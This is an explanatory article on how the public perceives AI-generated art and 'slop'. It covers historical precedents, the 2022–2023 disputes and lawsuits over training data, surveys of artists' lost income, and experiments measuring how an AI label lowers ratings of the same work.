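# Public perception of AI-generated art and the spread of AI slop

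## Machine-made art and its critics before 2022

AI-generated art is pictures, text, music and video that software makes almost entirely on its own after a person types a request. This software, called generative AI, produces new work from patterns in a great many existing works. In AI-assisted art, a person makes the work and uses such software for part of it. Image generators opened to the public in 2022, the chatbot ChatGPT followed that November, and song and video generators came within about two years. Their output now fills a good part of social feeds, music services, bookshops and game stores. The public both enjoys and resents it. The common word for the part people resent is "slop", meaning AI-generated content that seems low in quality or effort and comes in bulk. Although the technology is new, people had much of the same argument earlier about photographs, piano rolls and a fictional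 computer that wrote stories.

### How a request becomes a picture, a text or a song

Most of the image generators that reached the public in 2022 were diffusion models, and the method is still common. To build one, engineers start with a very large collection of captioned pictures and gradually add noise, or random speckles, to each picture until only noise remains. They then train a neural network, a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, to reverse the process by estimating the noise in a picture from the noisy picture and its caption. An automatic procedure compares the estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. In symbols, a noisy picture is √a × picture + √(1−a) × noise, where a falls from 1 (clean) to 0 (pure noise), and training makes the average squared difference between the actual and estimated noise as small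 as it can.

The same network can then start from speckle with no picture underneath. Suppose a user types "a fox in a raincoat, watercolour". A text-reading network turns the words into a list of numbers. The program fills a frame with random speckle, and the fox that results depends on which speckle it starts from. The image network uses the numbers to estimate the speckle in the frame, and the program removes some of it. These two steps typically repeat a few dozen times, with rough shapes appearing first and the fur and stitching last. Many systems make each estimate twice, once with the request and once without, and exaggerate the difference to make the picture match the words more closely.

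Text generators produce one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The network calculates a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, and the program picks one with some randomness, adds it to the end and repeats the process. In *What Is Authorship When Machines Can Write?*, the historian W. Patrick McCray compares this to a far more powerful version of a phone's autocomplete. Song generators rely on software that compresses recorded music into a sequence of codes, each representing a brief piece of sound. A model then either predicts the codes in order, as with text, or removes noise from a whole stretch of them at once, and a decoder turns the result into audio.

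Nearly all the expense of an AI generator is in training, which can cost a company many millions of dollars before it has any customers. After that, each picture takes a few seconds of a graphics chip's time and usually costs cents or less, though video costs more. A user can order a hundred portraits in a morning without looking at any of them, while a painter's hundredth portrait takes about as long as the first.

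### What people have asked of art

Anyone who denies that a machine-made picture is art has some requirement in mind, though not everyone says which. Skill is probably the oldest. Aristotle's word *techne*, translated as both "art" and "craft", meant a trained capacity to make things by correct reasoning. Another requirement is effort. John Locke argued in 1689 that people come to own what they have mixed their labour with, and a similar intuition seems to govern what people admire. The requirement of originality is usually traced to Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 made it the first property of genius, the talent for producing what no rule could have prescribed. Leo Tolstoy made expression central in *What Is Art?* (1897), arguing that the artist's task is to pass on a feeling the artist has lived through.

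The role of intention in art was tested in 1917, when Marcel Duchamp sent a urinal, signed "R. Mutt", to a New York exhibition that had promised to show anyone who paid the fee. The organisers quietly removed it, according to the London Review of Books. Much of the art world later came to believe that an artist's choice of an object can be enough to make it art.

A work can easily meet some of these requirements and not others. Duchamp's urinal has intention but no handiwork, while a good forgery has skill and effort but no originality. A generated picture can look highly skilled when nobody exercised the skill, a combination older critics rarely faced. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, reads copyright law as requiring intention, control over the making, and expression from an author. On that reading, an AI-assisted work can still have a human author,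 and some AI-generated works may have no author. Ordinary judgements of credit also seem to follow a person's contribution. In an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore, *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* found that participants generally gave a user more credit for good text when the language model had been trained on that user's own earlier writing.

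### Photographs, piano rolls and writing machines

The French poet Charles Baudelaire reviewed the Paris Salon of 1859, when photographers were exhibiting in the same building as the painters. He called photography a refuge for failed painters who were too untalented or lazy to finish their studies. He accepted it as a humble servant of science and the arts, useful for recording ruins and filling travellers' albums, but wanted it kept out of imaginative work. He also scorned the public, who he thought mistook exact copying for art and rushed to admire their own faces on metal plates. Photographers later took over much of the trade in cheap portraits, and museums now collect their work.

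In *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, the American bandleader John Philip Sousa (1906) complained that the phonograph and the player piano were replacing "human skill, intelligence, and soul". He compared the machines to the English sparrow, which Americans had welcomed before it multiplied into a pest. Much of the article concerns people who play at home. Sousa wrote that families were no longer buying the cheaper instruments, and that children who could hear music without practising would stop practising, which would eventually leave no amateurs or music teachers. He granted that the best machines gave some pleasure to households with no time to learn an instrument.

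Sousa also objected that manufacturers copied his marches onto rolls and cylinders without paying him, and he admitted to a personal interest. A federal appeals court had just ruled that a perforated roll was not a copy of the sheet music. *John Philip Sousa and 'The Menace of Mechanical Music'* places the article within a campaign for the copyright revision of 1909 and notes that the Sousa Band was itself a major recording ensemble. The industry answered at once, and *Cromelin Replies to Sousa* (1906), in the trade paper The Talking Machine World, reported that mechanical music was a blessing. In 1909 Congress gave composers a fixed royalty on each roll or record, which settled the dispute over payment but not the one over whether mechanical music had soul.

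The parallel with AI is close on payment but looser elsewhere. Someone still had to write the marches a phonograph played, whereas a generator trained on many existing marches can produce a new one without a composer.

In the 1930s, the German critic Walter Benjamin used the word "aura" for the authority a painting draws from its history and from existing in only one place. He argued that aura withers with photography and film, which have no single original. He only partly mourned this, because he thought art freed from ritual could serve a mass public and its politics. In a note to his essay, he quoted a gloomier argument by the novelist Aldous Huxley. Huxley estimated that Western Europe's population had a little more than doubled in a century, while the quantity of things to read and look at had grown at least twentyfold and perhaps a hundredfold. Even if wider schooling had tripled or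 quadrupled the number of talented people, he argued, output had grown much faster, so the share of trash had to be higher than ever. Benjamin's only comment was that this view was not progressive. People now have a similar worry about the volume of AI slop.

Others trace that worry back further. Wright's *AI Slop Is Older Than You Think* starts with the penny newspapers of the 1830s and the *New York Sun*, which in 1835 ran a six-part hoax about the astronomer John Herschel's discoveries of life on the Moon. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* describes a centuries-old pattern in which a new tool produces a flood of rubbish, audiences adapt, and some of the excess turns into the next generation's art. That may well happen again, but in the earlier cases people had to write, typeset or film each item, which limited how much they could produce.

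The historian Jill Lepore discusses early machine writing in *The Prehistory of AI Slop*, an essay published in *The New Yorker* in May 2026. According to the summary in Longreads (2026), people have been coaching machines to write for more than 70 years, and by the early 1960s there was enough computer writing to cause both excitement and panic. Solove (2026), in *What's AI Slop?*, quotes Lepore comparing machine-generated writing to molasses for its "smothering stickiness".

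In the early 1950s, Christopher Strachey programmed a computer at the University of Manchester to assemble love letters from a vocabulary of some 70 words. McCray quotes the line "You are my loving adoration." In 1953 Roald Dahl published "The Great Automatic Grammatizator", a story about an engineer and rejected writer, Adolph Knipe, who builds a machine that turns out dozens of passable stories. Knipe undersells human authors and then pays them to stop writing and lend him their names. The novelist Italo Calvino took a calmer view in a 1967 lecture, describing writing as a combinatorial game and a good author as already a kind of writing machine. He concluded that real machines would one day compose poems and novels.

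### AARON and other curiosities

For most of this period, computer art did not threaten anyone's living. People saw it at exhibitions or read about it in magazines. A London show in the 1960s included programs that produced imitation haiku and mock undergraduate essays, and McCray reports that critics asked whether it was art. In 1981 the magazine *Omni* printed a short story credited to RACTER, a program that combined randomly chosen words according to rules of grammar. A columnist for *Scientific American* claimed to be charmed. As late as 2017, when the researcher Janelle Shane trained a neural network on recipes and got Artichoke Gelatin Dogs, everyone understood the result as a joke. Longreads offers it as an example of what people would now call slop.

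The most sustained project was AARON, a program that drove plotting and painting machines. Harold Cohen, an established London painter, conceived it in the late 1960s after moving to the University of California, San Diego. The Whitney Museum's *Harold Cohen* (2024) calls it the earliest AI program for making art. Cohen developed it further at Stanford's AI laboratory from 1973 to 1975 and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, first showed it at Berkeley in 1974. The Tate in London and the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art later exhibited its work. Cohen kept working on AARON until his death in 2016.

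Unlike present generators, AARON did not train on other people's pictures, a difference that matters for the later disputes. Cohen worked out for himself how to close a shape or put one figure behind another, then wrote the rules in code. In the early years the machine drew the lines and Cohen often added the colour by hand. Nobody could say he had taken another artist's style, and his own labour was plain to see. The Art Newspaper (2024) reported that Christiane Paul, who curated the Whitney's exhibition, used the program to make the point that AI-generated art is more than 50 years old. The idea is that old, but the method that angered artists, training on other people's pictures, came later.

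### The sale of Edmond de Belamy

On October 25, 2018, Christie's in New York auctioned a print made with the newer method. *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry image of a stout man in a dark coat, had an estimate of $7,000 to $10,000. Bidding lasted more than six minutes and stopped at $350,000, or $432,500 with the buyer's premium, according to Artnet News' *The First AI-Generated Portrait Ever Sold at Auction Shatters Expectations, Fetching $432,500*. The buyer bid by telephone and stayed anonymous.

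Three young Frenchmen, Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Pierre Fautrel and Gauthier Vernier, had made the portrait under the name Obvious. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a forerunner of the diffusion model. In a GAN, one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, and training continues until the second network can no longer reliably do so. Obvious trained its GAN on 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th century, printed one result, put it in a gilt frame and signed it with part of the algorithm's formula.

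People disputed who deserved credit for the portrait before it was sold. Christie's, in *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence*, told readers that it was "not the product of a human mind". *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes how many people had contributed to it. Ian Goodfellow invented the GAN, and three other researchers built the version used. Robbie Barrat, then 19, had written code for generating Renaissance-style pictures and put it online for anyone to use, and Obvious appears to have changed it only lightly. Obvious received all the money. The German artist Mario Klingemann put Barrat's share of the real work at about 90 percent, while Caselles-Dupré conceded that little of the code was new but said that getting it to run had taken a lot of effort. Caselles-Dupré also said that the artist was the machine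 if the artist is whoever creates the image, but Obvious if it is whoever has the vision.

To study the dispute experimentally, Epstein and colleagues had participants read about an invented AI artwork and divide responsibility and money among the people behind it. Some read a description of the AI as a tool, and others read a description of it as an artist in its own right. The second group gave less credit to the human artist and more to the engineer who had built the algorithm. Both groups ranked the human artist first, then the curator who chose the picture, then the engineer, and last the people whose work had supplied the training material, a group that became much more vocal a few years later.

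In *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025) write that public discussion up to about 2020 was mostly about novelty and whether machines could be creative. They credit the Belamy sale with bringing the subject into the mainstream, and say that discussion shifted towards jobs and lawsuits from 2021 onwards.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers study public opinion of AI art in four ways, which often give different answers. The simplest is a poll. A poll with a proper sample can represent a whole country's views, but it records opinions about "AI art" in general, and one respondent may be picturing a portrait with six fingers while another thinks of a funny birthday song. Answers also depend on how the questions are worded, as the tool-and-artist experiment showed, and people who say they would avoid AI music may not do so.

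A label experiment isolates the effect of telling people who made a work. Researchers show everyone the same work, tell a randomly chosen half that a person made it and the other half that AI did, and compare the ratings. Because the split is random, a gap too large to be chance must come from the label. This gap, called the label effect, measures the attitudes people bring to a work. It doesn't show whether the work is good or whether someone scrolling through a feed would notice a label.

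In blind tests, viewers judge pictures without being told whether a person or a machine made them. Ahmed Elgammal of Rutgers University ran an early one, mixing human and machine paintings and asking viewers how inspiring they found each picture and whether a machine had made it. He told Christie's that the responses differed very little. How much viewers like a picture is poor evidence of whether they can identify its maker, and vice versa. Viewers also form their own beliefs about the maker, right or wrong, and this perceived authorship can affect their ratings even in a blind test. The results also depend heavily on who picks the pictures and how. Comparing the best of several hundred machine images with a random handful of human ones would favour the machine.

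The last kind of evidence is what people watch, play and pay for. Somebody spent $432,500 on the Belamy portrait, which is more than any poll respondent has to do, but an auction needs only two determined bidders, so the price reveals little about the public. The bidders also knew that AI was involved, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Christie’s Is First to Sell Art Made by Artificial Intelligence* describes that attribution as the entire draw of an otherwise mundane portrait. Online, the usual measure is engagement, the views, likes, comments and shares that platforms count and use to decide what to show next. A view may come from a person who enjoyed the video, one who watched in disbelief, or one who had no idea that AI was involved, and the platform's own recommendations raise or lower the totals. Upload counts are an even weaker guide to taste, because when songs cost almost nothing to make,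 a music service can hold a million that nobody has played.

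## 2022 and 2023: image generators reach the public and artists object

In January 2021 OpenAI published sample pictures from DALL-E, a program that drew whatever a caption described, but did not let the public use it. DALL-E 2 followed on April 6, 2022, with a long waiting list. Many people who tried an image generator that spring used DALL-E Mini, a free and much weaker imitation whose smeared faces became a running joke on social media. By the end of September anyone could make convincing pictures with three tools, and the first major dispute over them had already begun.

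### From waiting list to mass tool

Midjourney, a small company in San Francisco, opened its image generator to the public on July 12, 2022. Users typed requests into the chat service Discord, where everyone else in the channel could see the requests and the results, so beginners learned by copying. On August 22 the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion and let anyone download the trained network. Hobbyists could run it for free on a good gaming computer and retrain it on pictures they chose, and the company could not withdraw the copies they had downloaded. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its generator, DALL-E 2, on September 28, when it reported 1.5 million users and more than two million new pictures a day. A request that returned four pictures cost about 13 cents once a user's free credits ran out.

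Much of this was play, but some users took it more seriously. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, by Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, mentions the artist Cosmo Wenman, who made pictures in Midjourney with three blind researchers. Wenman called the technology "essentially moveable type for visual rhetoric", which fairly describes its appeal to people who have ideas but cannot draw.

### Five disputes

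In late August 2022, a picture made with Midjourney won first prize, worth $300, in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition for emerging artists. Jason Allen, who ran a tabletop games company in the state, had entered the picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which shows robed figures in front of a huge round window. He posted the news online, and within days thousands of strangers were accusing him of cheating. They objected that he had not done the work and that the judges had not understood what they were looking at. Allen had signed the entry "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney" and said he had spent about 80 hours writing prompts, selecting images and retouching them. Both judges admitted they had not known Midjourney was an AI generator, but said they would have given him the prize anyway.

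The artists who protested at ArtStation had more to lose, because game and film studios use the site to find artists to hire. In December 2022 members noticed AI-generated pictures among the featured work, and hundreds of them posted the same image, a red "no" sign over the letters AI, until it filled the front page. They did not want to compete for attention with pictures from software that had probably been trained on their own portfolios. ArtStation declined to ban AI-generated work and offered a "NoAI" tag for artists who wanted to forbid training. Many members thought companies should have to ask permission instead of leaving artists to opt out.

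The German photographer Boris Eldagsen wanted to provoke an argument when he entered *The Electrician*, a sepia portrait of two women that he had made with DALL-E 2, in the Sony World Photography Awards. It won the open competition's creative category, but he turned the prize down at the London ceremony in April 2023. He said that he had wanted to find out whether competitions were ready for AI pictures and that they were not. He argued that AI images and photographs are different things and should not compete. The organisers replied that he had told them about the AI before they announced the result, and accused him of misleading them about his intentions. Eldagsen still makes AI images, so his refusal was hardly a protest against the tools.

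*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine that pays 12 cents a word, received so many machine-written stories in early 2023 that it closed submissions until March. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had been banning a handful of plagiarists a month. In January, soon after ChatGPT appeared, he banned about 100 people for sending machine-written stories. By February 20 he had received about 500 more such stories that month, compared with about 700 from human writers. Clarke said that most of the people sending them came from outside science fiction and were following online advice about easy money. He kept his detection methods private, so the count rests on his judgement, though he also said that the stories were very bad and easy to spot. He complained that his staff were losing hours and that new writers' stories could get buried.

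In April 2023 someone using the name Ghostwriter977 released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that seemed to feature the Canadian stars Drake and The Weeknd. A person had written and sung it, then used AI to make the vocals sound like theirs. Unlike the stories sent to *Clarkesworld*, the song was popular, with about 600,000 plays on Spotify and many millions on TikTok before Universal Music Group, which releases both singers' records, got it removed. Universal objected to the imitation and to AI companies' training on its artists' recordings. Ghostwriter977 claimed to have written songs for major labels for almost no pay.

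### What artists told researchers

Artists who joined protests were not a representative sample of their profession. Between March and September 2023, Lovato and colleagues surveyed 459 people who called themselves artists. They recruited about half through social media, flyers and artists' groups, and the rest through a commercial survey panel. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein later reanalysed the answers of the 252 who were practising in the United States. Of these, 60.6% agreed that AI art models were a threat to art workers, 46.0% agreed that the models were a positive development in art, and 81.0% wanted developers to disclose which works they train on.

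The first two figures add up to more than 100% because 55 artists (21.8%) agreed with both statements. Nearly half of the artists who welcomed the technology also saw it as a threat. The two views are compatible, since a painter may think that generators open up new kinds of picture and also that they will put illustrators out of work. Among artists who had used an image generator, 29.7% held both views, compared with 10.9% of those who had not. The survey can't show whether using the tools changed artists' minds or whether those with mixed feelings were more willing to try them.

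Only 104 of the 252 artists fitted the usual division into those who see a threat and those who see a useful tool, and news coverage pays little attention to the rest. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein sorted 125 articles, podcasts, legal filings and other documents by topic and found that 38.1% of the text dealt with the philosophy of creativity and 7.5% with governance and rights.

The sample behind all these percentages included few of the digital artists and illustrators who filled ArtStation's front page, and who would probably have been more pessimistic. The 252 respondents included 108 painters and 49 photographers, but only 11 digital artists and six illustrators.

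A larger survey in 2025 found the same mixture. The Strategic National Arts Alumni Project asked more than 2,000 American arts and design graduates about AI and turned the results into a short film the next year. According to Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026), 90% expressed scepticism about AI output, including worries over copyright, privacy and the environment, while about half already used AI professionally. Some people in the film welcome AI as a tool, but one artist who had hesitated to use it was told to "get over it". Professional use of AI is therefore weak evidence that artists approve of it.

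### Training without consent

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, an automatically compiled list of web addresses and captions for 5.85 billion pictures. Neither Stability AI nor the German non-profit that compiled the list asked the pictures' creators for permission. Many artists regard this as the original wrong, whether or not anyone loses commissions.

Defenders say a network learns much as an art student does, by looking at thousands of pictures without asking anyone and keeping only general patterns. The size of the file partly supports them. Stable Diffusion came to about four gigabytes after training on some two billion pictures, or roughly two bytes per picture, far too little to store them all. But it did store some of them. For *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the captions of the 350,000 pictures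 that recurred most often in the training set as prompts and got back about 100 near-copies. Popular work is more likely to be copied this way because it recurs more often. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* reports that the cover of *A Bit Lost*, a children's book by Chris Haughton, appeared 88 times in one dataset.

Comparing an image generator to a student also leaves out the company that sells the result, and many artists object mainly to that company profiting. Half of the artists in the survey by Lovato and colleagues did not need payment for the use of their work in training, but cared who profited from it. The most common answer, chosen by 22.8%, was that they wanted no profit for themselves or for companies. Writers in Britain are more inclined to want payment. In a survey of 13,574 members of a British authors' collecting society,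 reported in Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, about 81% said they would welcome a collective licence for AI training. Only 7% of those who knew that AI companies had used their work had given permission.

Some photographers have withdrawn their pictures from public view. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that Britain's Association of Photographers found 46% fewer publicly visible photographs on its members' websites. The association attributed the drop mainly to fear of scraping, the automatic copying of web pages.

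### The lawsuits

In January 2023 three American artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, brought the first class action against makers of image generators. The copyright claims continue against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and the case has no trial date. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the judge will hear arguments on September 29, 2027 about whether the artists may sue on behalf of others and whether the case can be decided without a trial.

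Most such cases depend on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. Judges consider why the defendant copied, what kind of work it was, how much the defendant took and how the copying affects the market for the original. A use with a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to qualify. AI companies say that training is transformative because a model learns from a book or picture and does not republish it. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, denies this in a brief against OpenAI. It argues that a market in training licences already exists, so companies that train without paying do measurable harm.

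As of November 5, 2026, US courts had not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work without permission is fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on fair use in suits brought by authors. The judge in the Meta case added that training without permission will often be illegal because a generator can flood the market with competing works, but that the plaintiffs had failed to prove it. His reasoning is close to an economic version of the everyday complaint about slop. On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence from ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to build a rival legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling helps artists less than it may seem to.

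In the largest payment so far, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries. A judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement does not decide whether training itself is lawful, and visual artists get nothing from it unless they own rights in the books. In music, Universal and Warner have settled with makers of song generators and agreed to license recordings to them.

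Lawsuits continue to accumulate, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight new ones in that month alone. Individual artists have struggled in court. A federal judge in California dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had stripped copyright information from art used in training, though the artist may try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics, another California judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" in a remark at a hearing, not in a ruling, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

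### Lost income

In 2022 the loss of work to generative AI was mostly a prediction. By January 2024 a quarter of illustrators in a Society of Authors survey said they had lost work to it, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. The newest figures come from a 2026 survey of 549 illustrators by Britain's Association of Illustrators, reported by the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (2026) in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会*. In that survey, 46% had lost work at some point because clients used generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. Among those who could put a figure on their losses, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in the past 12 months, and almost a quarter had lost £10,000 or more.

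The illustrators' remaining work had also changed. Clients had sent AI-generated pictures to 62% of those surveyed as part of a brief, and had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw one. Pressure to lower fees had affected 31%. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comics artists had also lost jobs to AI and taken jobs tidying up its output.

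These numbers are probably too high, because illustrators who had lost work had more reason to respond. The association collected answers through an open web form, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, where it said it wanted evidence to present to decision-makers. It also warned against blaming AI for everything, since a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets were hurting illustrators as well. One artist quoted in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* remembers book covers paying around £450 fifteen years ago and now gets offers of £350, a decline that may well have started before these tools existed.

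Losing work to AI also doesn't necessarily mean earning less overall. In the photographers' survey, 58% of about 600 respondents had lost work to generative AI, yet respondents' income was up 10% on the year. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about 12% had lost income in Japan, where the question was about income rather than jobs.

People who doubt the gloomier forecasts point to this gap. Makridis, a researcher at the polling company Gallup, argues that early data show artistic work reorganising around a new technology rather than collapsing. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that American job advertisements for creative professionals rose over six months, and describes the change as "redistribution rather than replacement". But Adobe sells AI tools, and the advertisements it counted are for salaried posts,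 whereas illustrators mostly live on commissions that no one advertises. Both sides could be right about different people, since a studio may hire another designer who is good with AI and stop ordering drawings from three freelancers.

### Imitation of personal style

In September 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that users of image generators had included the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of dragons and battles, in about 93,000 requests, far more than had included Picasso's. Rutkowski worried that people searching for his work would soon find mostly imitations. That autumn, a hobbyist retrained Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and put the result online under her name. Mengert said that it felt invasive and that she did not own some of the pictures, which she had drawn for clients.

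The usual answer is that nobody owns a style. Copyright protects particular works, and artists have always learned by imitating one another. If the law gave Rutkowski exclusive rights to glowing skies and armoured riders, it would have to give the same rights to the painters he learned from. AI companies use the same argument in court. The photography company EVOX is suing over about 104,000 pictures of cars, and PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports the defendants' reply that the outputs copy only a photographic "look".

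This seems right as a matter of copyright, and changing it would be a bad idea, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. A human imitator needs years to learn a style and usually ends up with their own, while Mengert's imitator needed only 32 files and her name. The use of artists' names may matter legally, because the class action's remaining claims against Midjourney include some under the Lanham Act, a trademark law that also forbids false endorsement. The artists point to a list of about 4,700 names that Midjourney's founder had shared as styles the program could produce.

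Film studios have a stronger legal claim than an illustrator known for a way of drawing, because copyright protects recognisable characters but not a style. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* describes how they opposed Midjourney's attempt to narrow the case in 2026.

### Deception

The judges in Colorado did not know what Midjourney was, and many of Clarke's contributors hoped he would believe they had written their stories themselves. *Why children's book illustrators are angry about AI*, a May 2023 blog post by an author and illustrator, similarly complains about self-publishers who take credit for illustrations they did not make. The author acknowledges that this practice is older than AI but says that AI "added rocket fuel to the fire".

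Users of the tools reply that artists have never had to disclose their equipment. Photographers don't disclose retouching, and Allen did name his software, in a competition whose rules allowed digital technology. Some also fear that audiences will think less of anything made with AI, however much work a person put in, so that disclosing it would hurt them more than staying silent. This is a decent defence of a designer who uses AI to tidy a background, but a poor one for someone who sends a magazine a story under a false claim of authorship, since the editor is paying for a writer's work and the sender knows it.

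Even so, creative workers have moved towards not disclosing their use of AI. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports on a survey of 1,033 creative workers by Envato, a company that sells design templates and AI tools. About 58% used AI every day, and more than half did not tell their clients. In the illustrators' survey, by contrast, about 98% wanted labels on AI-generated content.

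## How an AI label changes what people think of the same work

Designers who hide their use of AI from clients presumably expect that clients would think less of the work if they knew. Psychologists have been testing that expectation since at least 2006, often by showing people a picture and lying about who made it. In most of these experiments, people rate a work lower when they believe a machine made it. Their ratings of how much they like a picture tend to drop slightly, while their ratings of how profound it is or how much it is worth tend to drop more. A few experiments found no drop, and researchers still disagree about why it occurs in the others.

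### How the experiments work

Suppose viewers rate two truthfully labeled portraits from 1 to 7, one by a painter and one from an image generator. The painter's portrait averages 5.5 and the generated one 4.5. Viewers may have rated the painter's portrait higher because it is better, because they dislike the label "made by AI" on the other one, or both.

To find out, the researchers swap the labels for a randomly chosen half of the viewers. With the false labels, the painter's portrait falls to 5.1 and the generated one rises to 4.9. Each portrait therefore scores 0.4 lower under the AI label, which is the label effect. The other 0.6 comes from the pictures themselves, since the painter's portrait still scores 0.6 higher when both have the same label (5.5 against 4.9, or 5.1 against 4.5). With enough viewers, the random choice evens out differences in taste between the two groups.

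Many researchers use only AI-generated pictures and tell viewers that people painted half of them. If each picture appears under both labels, differences in picture quality can't explain why viewers judge the two groups differently. Viewers may not believe the labels, though, and most checks show only that viewers noticed them. Disbelief would probably make the labels' effect look smaller than it is.

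Researchers usually report the gap as Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average. If it is 1.3 points, a gap of 0.65 points gives a d of 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. At a d of 0.5, a random viewer who saw the human label has about a 64% chance of giving a higher rating than a random viewer who saw the AI label, compared with 50% if labels made no difference.

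### Mixed results before 2023

Musicians were arguing about machine composers well before psychologists took an interest. Metacreation Lab's *Human Bias Against AI Composed Music* mentions the controversy over a 1981 program that the composer David Cope wrote to imitate other composers' styles. In 2006 Moffat and Kelly played a small group of listeners pieces by people and by computers, and later revealed which was which. According to *A survey on the uptake of Music AI Software*, they found that listeners were biased against the computer pieces, and that musicians were more biased than the others.

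Hong and Curran got a different result in 2019, when they compared human and AI art with 228 participants. People rated the AI works lower for artistic merit, but knowing who had made the works did not change the ratings. A year later, Ragot and colleagues, with a large sample, found that people rated paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they thought an AI had made them.

Tigre Moura and Maw (2021) ran a survey and an experiment for *Artificial intelligence became Beethoven*. In the survey, people took a rather negative view of AI music, said they were unlikely to buy it, and thought musicians who used AI were less credible. In the experiment, however, telling listeners about the automation did not significantly change their opinion of the music.

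### Larger experiments since 2023

For *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues randomly labeled 30 paintings from the AI art website Artbreeder as "human-created" or "AI-created" for each viewer. In their first study, 149 people rated every painting from 1 to 5. Ratings were higher under the human label for liking (d = 0.17), beauty (d = 0.22), profundity (d = 0.47) and worth (d = 0.61). The pattern held in a second study of 148 people, where the human label added about a quarter of a point to liking and half a point to worth.

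Horton and colleagues (2023), in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, ran six experiments with 2,965 people, starting in 2017. They mixed lesser-known paintings by artists such as Andy Warhol and Paul Gauguin with AI-generated pictures in the same styles, then randomly labeled the pictures as human-made or AI-made. In the first experiment, 119 people rated 28 pictures on qualities from brightness to skill, and the AI label lowered the combined score by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.51). More than 70% of these participants said they could not have told the paintings from the AI pictures without the labels.

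Those viewers saw both labels in turn, which tends to encourage comparison. In the second experiment, each of 415 people saw only one kind of labelling. Pictures with AI labels still seemed less skilful and less expensive than unlabelled ones, but the gaps in qualities such as colourfulness and complexity mostly disappeared. Of the people who saw only AI labels, 87% counted the vast majority of the pictures as art. Someone who sees a single labelled picture in a shop or a feed is closer to this second group, so the larger effects found when people see both labels probably overstate the label's effect in those settings.

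Comparison with AI art can also help human artists. Horton and colleagues showed a representative sample of 709 Americans two pictures each and always credited the second to a person. Viewers found the second picture more creative when the first was labeled as AI-made than when it was labeled as human-made. In the last experiment, 527 people saw a painting by a fictional artist, Avery Taylor, who had supposedly collaborated with an AI program. They rated it below paintings credited to a person alone and above paintings credited to an AI alone. They thought Taylor had done 54% of the work if they had first seen a painting credited to an AI, and 37% if they had first seen one credited to a person.

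In Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel's *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (2025), 316 Americans each looked at one Midjourney picture of a woman in a street, a river landscape or a castle in the clouds. Half read that the artist was Mika J. Baker, born in 1956, and half that it was a generative AI. Appreciation averaged 4.93 out of 7 when the picture was credited to Baker and 4.32 when it was credited to AI (d = 0.47). Because each person saw only one picture, this is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on showing people both labels.

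Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), found an apparently larger effect among 60 students in Shanghai, who rated 80 AI-generated paintings for creativity, aesthetic value, delicacy and liking. The differences between labels ranged from d = 0.63 to d = 0.92. One weakness is that each painting kept the same label throughout, but a separate group of 62 people had rated the paintings without labels and saw no difference between the two sets.

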